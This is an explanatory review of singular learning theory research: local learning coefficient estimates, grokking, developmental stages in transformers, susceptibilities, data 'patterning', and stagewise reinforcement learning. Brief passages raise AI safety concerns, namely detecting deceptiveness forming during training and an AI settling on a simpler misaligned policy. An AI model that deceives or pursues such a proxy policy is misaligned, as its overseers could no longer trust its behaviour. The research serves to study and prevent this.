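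Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had higher test accuracy and a lower LLC. Most of the networks reached a training loss of about zero, so training loss could not have distinguished them. Adding an explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the LLC.

Nobody knows the true LLC of these networks, so Lau and colleagues compared only relative values. They used the same sampler settings throughout each comparison and removed the negative and divergent estimates by hand. They say such estimates were rare and only widened the error bars.

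The bigger limitation is that each training setting may change the LLC and the accuracy separately. A higher learning rate could improve accuracy for one reason and lower the LLC for another. A stronger test would be to train many networks with identical settings and check whether those with a lower LLC make fewer mistakes on new images.

The estimates may also partly reflect ordinary flatness. In the learning rate comparison, the sampler took 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10^(−7). If n is CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. If the loss is again treated as a bowl, a direction with curvature h reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−2.8h) of its full contribution by the end of the run (this calculation isn't in the paper). This fraction is 94% for a curvature of 1 and 24% for a curvature of 0.1. Two solutions with the same λ could therefore get different estimates because one is flatter. Large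 training steps tend to keep SGD out of sharply curved regions, so flatness could produce some of the observed pattern.

Lau and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the link between the learning coefficient and generalization holds outside Bayesian learning. Three years later, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) still describes the link between the local learning coefficient and generalization as empirical, with no theoretical guarantee.

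### When the estimator fails

Lau and colleagues say that step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the sampler diverge. They advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low.

The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This happens when the sampler finds settings with a lower loss than w*, either because training had not reached a minimum or because the sampler moved into a better region. Smaller steps or shorter runs make this less likely, but the sampler may then explore too little. A stronger pull toward w* also helps, but if it is too strong, the estimate mostly reflects the pull instead of the shape of the loss.

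Choosing the temperature is also a problem in large models. The theoretically justified choice is β = 1/log n, but in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) found this value too small for stable estimates in language models. They instead fixed nβ at 30, with a pull of γ = 300. By the bowl formula above, a direction then needs a curvature of 10 to count for half of its correct value. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the temperature they choose and may be systematically biased.

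### Compression as an independent check

The true LLC of a language model is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues looked for another quantity that should depend on it. If a network is very degenerate, its weights should be storable less precisely without the network performing much worse. They tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at many points in training.

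They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Copies with a higher LLC needed more levels. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for each model (1 would be a perfect fit), though they left some copies out of these fits.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC rises during training and will correlate with anything else that rises steadily. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the number of levels against the training step instead. Comparing models that had trained for equally long but differed in LLC would show whether the fit reflects more than this shared trend.

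Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC could mostly be compressed less, but the relationship flattened out late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, but when they added the same amount of noise to every weight, the trend was more complicated. Removing attention heads, the components that move information between words, produced curves too irregular to use.

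Their theory also doesn't predict the measured numbers. They prove that, under realizability, λ log n is the leading extra cost of describing n data points with a singular model. A less formal argument gives the bits needed per parameter as about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated increase in loss. With ε = 0.5 this is λ/d, which can't exceed half a bit, but storing even two levels takes one bit. The omitted constants must therefore matter a lot at this tolerance. The argument also predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, is linear in λ, but the reported fits use the number of levels itself.

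The experiment suggests the estimator detects something real in models with billions of parameters, though one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU. The experiment doesn't test generalization. Pythia's LLC rises during training while the models get better at predicting text, so a lower LLC doesn't always mean a better model. In the theory, λ determines which solution is favored only when the solutions fit about equally well.

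### Grokking

Grokking offers such a comparison. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later starts to generalize, although its training accuracy has hardly changed. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in networks that learn modular addition and have one hidden layer, which squares its inputs. They are from outside Murfet's group but used Timaeus's software.

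In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased. Although they calculated it from the training data alone, it carried information about generalization that training accuracy did not.

The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure that adds up the curvature in all directions, did nearly as well. It followed the LLC closely through the onset of generalization and separated from it only after the network had finished learning, when the LLC continued to fall and the trace began to rise. This shows that the LLC estimator measures more than total curvature, but the difference appeared too late to help predict generalization.

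Cullen and colleagues interpret the result as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. Their formulas don't establish this. For K hidden neurons and arithmetic modulo p, the formula for the generalizing solution gives K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896 in the main experiment. The formula for the memorizing solution gives at most pK/2, or 27,136, which is lower. The two values aren't comparable, because the second formula holds the hidden layer's weights fixed and counts only the output weights. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the measured curve.

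The value of 80,896 is also only 512 below half the number of parameters. That difference comes entirely from the freedom to rescale each neuron, the symmetry Murfet called a boring technicality. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may have a lower LLC than the formula gives, for example if it effectively uses fewer neurons.

They also found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, even though networks of every width eventually generalized. The λ/n formula can't be used here either, because it assumes plentiful data and there are only 53² = 2,809 possible sums, far fewer than 80,896.

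Comparisons between architectures are risky because λ measures complexity relative to one model, as the dispute over Skalse's polynomial showed. Lau and colleagues constructed a one-parameter model whose LLC is 1/2 when the correct function is simple and only 1/16 when it is a random lookup table.

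## Can the theory predict or shape what a network learns during training?

In the free energy formula, nL + λ log n, the first term grows in proportion to the amount of data, n, and the second grows far more slowly. Most of the posterior weight can therefore be on a simple but inaccurate solution when there is little data, then shift to a more complex and accurate one as data increases. Murfet's group calls such a shift a phase transition. Timaeus's first research agenda, developmental interpretability, was based on the hope that networks trained by SGD go through similar transitions, and that researchers could understand a finished network by studying these transitions one at a time.

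### A worked example

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 20.

| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 218.2 | A |
| 6,600 | 704.0 | 703.9 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 984.2 | B |

Compared with A, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.02n, and its extra complexity raises it by 15 log n. These are equal when n/log n = 750, or n is about 6,600. Around that point the posterior weight shifts sharply from A to B, because it depends exponentially on free energy. At 6,000 data points A has about 36,000 times the weight of B, and at 7,200 B has about 48,000 times the weight of A. The terms the formula omits can move the switch. If they lowered A's free energy by 10 relative to B's, it would come more than 500 data points later.

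This calculation is about a probability distribution over all parameter settings. SGD has only one setting at a time and changes it in small steps. If a ridge of high loss separates A from B, SGD may never reach B, no matter how much data there is.

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that a training run is like a single particle, which in physics has no phase transitions. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both kinds of change.

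Their plan was to detect each transition, find the weights involved and work out what structure had formed. In the best case, developers could stop training when they saw something like deceptiveness forming. The researchers also listed ways the plan could fail. Most important structures might form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort them, or so large that each involved most of the network. The structures might also be too isolated from each other to provide an understanding of the whole network.

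### The toy model

The first test was on a toy model of superposition, a network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues used a version with 18 parameters in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). It compresses six input numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input has its own arrow in the plane, and Chen and colleagues proved that the loss surface is level at certain arrangements where the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

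The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. Chen and colleagues calculated from the free energy formula that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600. They then sampled the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

This is the clearest case of an experiment confirming a number the theory had predicted. But the two leading terms alone can't have produced the prediction, because they put the switch near 450, or near 1,000 if the loss includes the factor of one half in the model's definition (this calculation is not in the paper). The smaller terms evidently matter at this scale.

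The results for SGD were less direct. Chen and colleagues ran it 400 times on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed flat for long periods at values that matched the arrangements they had classified, then dropped suddenly. The estimated LLC was higher after each drop. But they never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch they had predicted and confirmed for the posterior.

They therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that if SGD switches between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some amount of data, but the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two.

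### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to transformers, the kind of network that language models use, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 parameters that had to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, marked a new stage wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for what had changed in each stage.

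| Training steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common short phrases and starts to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads start to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

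Induction heads complete repeated phrases. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, heads in the first layer help find the earlier "the", and the induction heads copy the "cat" that came after it. Together these heads form the induction circuit, which interpretability researchers already knew well.

The regression model first learned to always predict zero, the best guess without using its examples. It then learned to use the examples. Later it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones.

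The theory did not predict any of these stages. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and interpreted them afterwards, and a matching change is easier to find when there are many measurements to choose from. Two results support the method: other random seeds gave similar stages, and Hessian-based measures did not show clear boundaries in the regression model.

The LLC also fell in some stages, including the third stage of the language model, whereas it rises in the standard account of phase transitions. The free energy formula allows a fall if the loss stays the same or improves, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory of how networks develop explains it.

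The claims became more cautious over time. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a post accompanying the first version, said in-context learning "emerges in discrete, interpretable developmental stages". The later version describes two case studies in which stages "roughly coincided" with changes in the models, and leaves showing that degeneracy causes those changes to future work. The word "drives" in the title, replaced by "and" in another version, therefore overstates the evidence.

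Timaeus was more confident. In a progress report on the funding site Manifund, it called the project a major success and wrote that the main predictions of the theory and the agenda "have been validated in a number of different settings". The toy model supports this claim for the posterior. In the transformers, the LLC helped locate changes, but nobody had predicted what would change or when.

### Susceptibilities

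One LLC for a whole network can't show which part of the network has changed, or which data the change relates to. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with susceptibilities, an idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, a susceptibility measures how strongly the posterior average of some quantity, measured on one part of the network, responds to a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text or slightly more weight on one token in one context.

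Baker and colleagues proved that one can calculate this response without changing the data or retraining:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

L is the loss on all the data, and ℓ is the loss on the token of interest. φ is the rise in L when only the weights of one attention head vary. The covariance is over settings sampled near the trained weights, with the same kind of sampler that estimates the LLC. This amounts to changing the weights slightly many times and checking whether the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on that token. If they raise it more than they raise the loss on the average token, the head probably helps to predict that token. If they tend to lower it, the head probably suppresses that token.

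Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter language model and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern, which mostly separated the ends of words from their beginnings, explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. The same happened in all four training runs they examined.

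Baker and colleagues knew which heads to expect because earlier studies of the same model had identified the circuit, partly by looking at which tokens its heads attend to. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known structure. They consider the quality of the sampling its main weakness and say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar values into 510 clusters, including ones for variable names in mathematics, brackets after function names, and words such as "thus" and "therefore". Tokens in the same cluster still had similar susceptibilities in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

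The theory gives a reason to expect clusters, because tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities, provided the model has learned the pattern they share. But Gordon and colleagues could only identify the clusters afterwards, because predicting which ones would appear requires knowing the full distribution of the text.

As a check, they compared the clusters with features that sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Half of the clusters had a match, which supports those clusters, but the comparison doesn't show whether the rest are structures the autoencoders missed.

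### Working backwards to the training data

If susceptibilities show how a change in the data affects a network's internal structure, one can also start from a desired structure and work out what data would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning. Let dh be a small change in the mix of training data, dμ the resulting change in the internal measurements, and χ the matrix of susceptibilities. Then

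dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired dμ, if any change can.

Their first test was on the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to score training tokens by how strongly they involved the induction circuit. They then trained new models, four for each weight, in which the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier, and the models with a weight of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

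Wang and Murfet predicted these effects, but anyone might have guessed that removing repeated phrases from the training signal would prevent the formation of a circuit that completes repeated phrases. The method's contribution was to find the relevant tokens automatically.

In the other test, small transformers had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1 because it rejects them, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

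Both solutions have the same training loss, so according to the theory the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for training examples that affected the LLCs of the two solutions differently. One type was a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(()())))". Adding more of these should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and push training towards counting. Another type had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and adding more of these should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

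They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 networks learned to count. This is the best evidence so far that the theory can help people choose between solutions that look identical on the training data. The added strings don't show which rule to learn, because both rules reject them.

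The theory predicted the mechanism correctly in only one case. On the "almost nested" data, the LLC rose at nesting solutions and hardly changed at counting ones, as expected. On the "almost equal" data, it should have risen at counting solutions, but it fell everywhere, and most at nesting solutions. The gap between the two LLCs still changed in the predicted direction, and so did the outcome. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for a method that assumes tiny ones. It is also possible that the extra examples influenced SGD directly and that the change in the LLC didn't cause the result.

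Retraining has also confirmed a prediction in a larger model. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate grids of occupied and empty sites in which a connected path runs from bottom to top. They calculated susceptibilities from the sites that had to be occupied to keep a path possible, and predicted that sparse grids should make the rule easier to learn. New models learned it faster when trained on a sparser mix of grids and more slowly when trained on a denser one.

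### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to act by trial and reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which the expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem requires that no possible sequence of events earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the model contains an optimal policy.

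Elliott and colleagues used the theory to predict that, during SGD, regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and the LLC would rise at each drop. They tested this with a simulated mouse, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers, that looked for cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

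The mouse typically went through three stages. At first it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average LLC estimates for these stages were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

Both predictions held, but they were not very risky. The toy model had already shown falling loss and rising LLC in 2023, and the predictions did not include when the drops would happen or what the mouse would do in each stage. Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings for the 25 networks to get both transitions in as many runs as possible. With other settings, some runs skipped the middle stage.

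The middle stage shows why the result might matter for safety. A mouse at that stage often finds the cheese, but it is actually heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that the posterior may favour this simpler, worse policy at that amount of data, whereas people usually blame such failures on too little computing power or a poor optimizer. By the same argument, an AI system could settle on a misaligned policy because it is simpler than the intended one and earns only slightly less reward.

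### How the aim changed

The 2023 agenda was mainly about observing training. By November 2024, Hoogland was telling Filan in AXRP's *38.2* (2024) that Timaeus wanted to get its tools working on frontier models as quickly as possible, while Murfet and his students concentrated on theory. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and others, focused on data, with a subtitle stating that AI alignment "requires understanding how data shapes structure and generalisation". Wang and Murfet cite it for the point that two models can do equally well on every evaluation and still behave differently in new situations. Patterning follows from this concern because it tries to control which structure forms, not just how well the model scores.

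Outside opinion of the original agenda was mostly favourable. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the agenda undersold the case for phase transitions. He argued that anyone can watch where a network's behaviour is heading while it changes slowly, so sudden changes are what safety researchers need to detect. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the wider area.

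In a later review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, called developmental interpretability "one of the most interesting extant AI alignment research agendas". But she doubted that phase transitions should be its main subject, since explaining generalization would be important with or without them. She also thought the theory lacked two essential pieces: a link from ideal Bayesian learning to SGD or some other practical algorithm, and an account of what is special about neural networks. She wrote that with both, it would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

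Another reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether the group expected to be able to predict transitions. Murfet answered that λ seemed to reveal transitions earlier than the loss did, at least in the toy model, but that he didn't know whether this was early enough to detect a structure when it starts to form.

Resolution's founders acknowledged in 2026 that the theory may show when to intervene but not what to aim for, and the bracket experiment illustrates this limit. Before they chose the data, Wang and Murfet knew both rules, could tell from a simple test which one a network had learned, and had trained networks that learned each. To use patterning against deception in the same way, someone would first need a measurement that distinguishes a deceptive network from an honest one. Wang and Murfet say that how the quantities they can control relate to safety needs further study.
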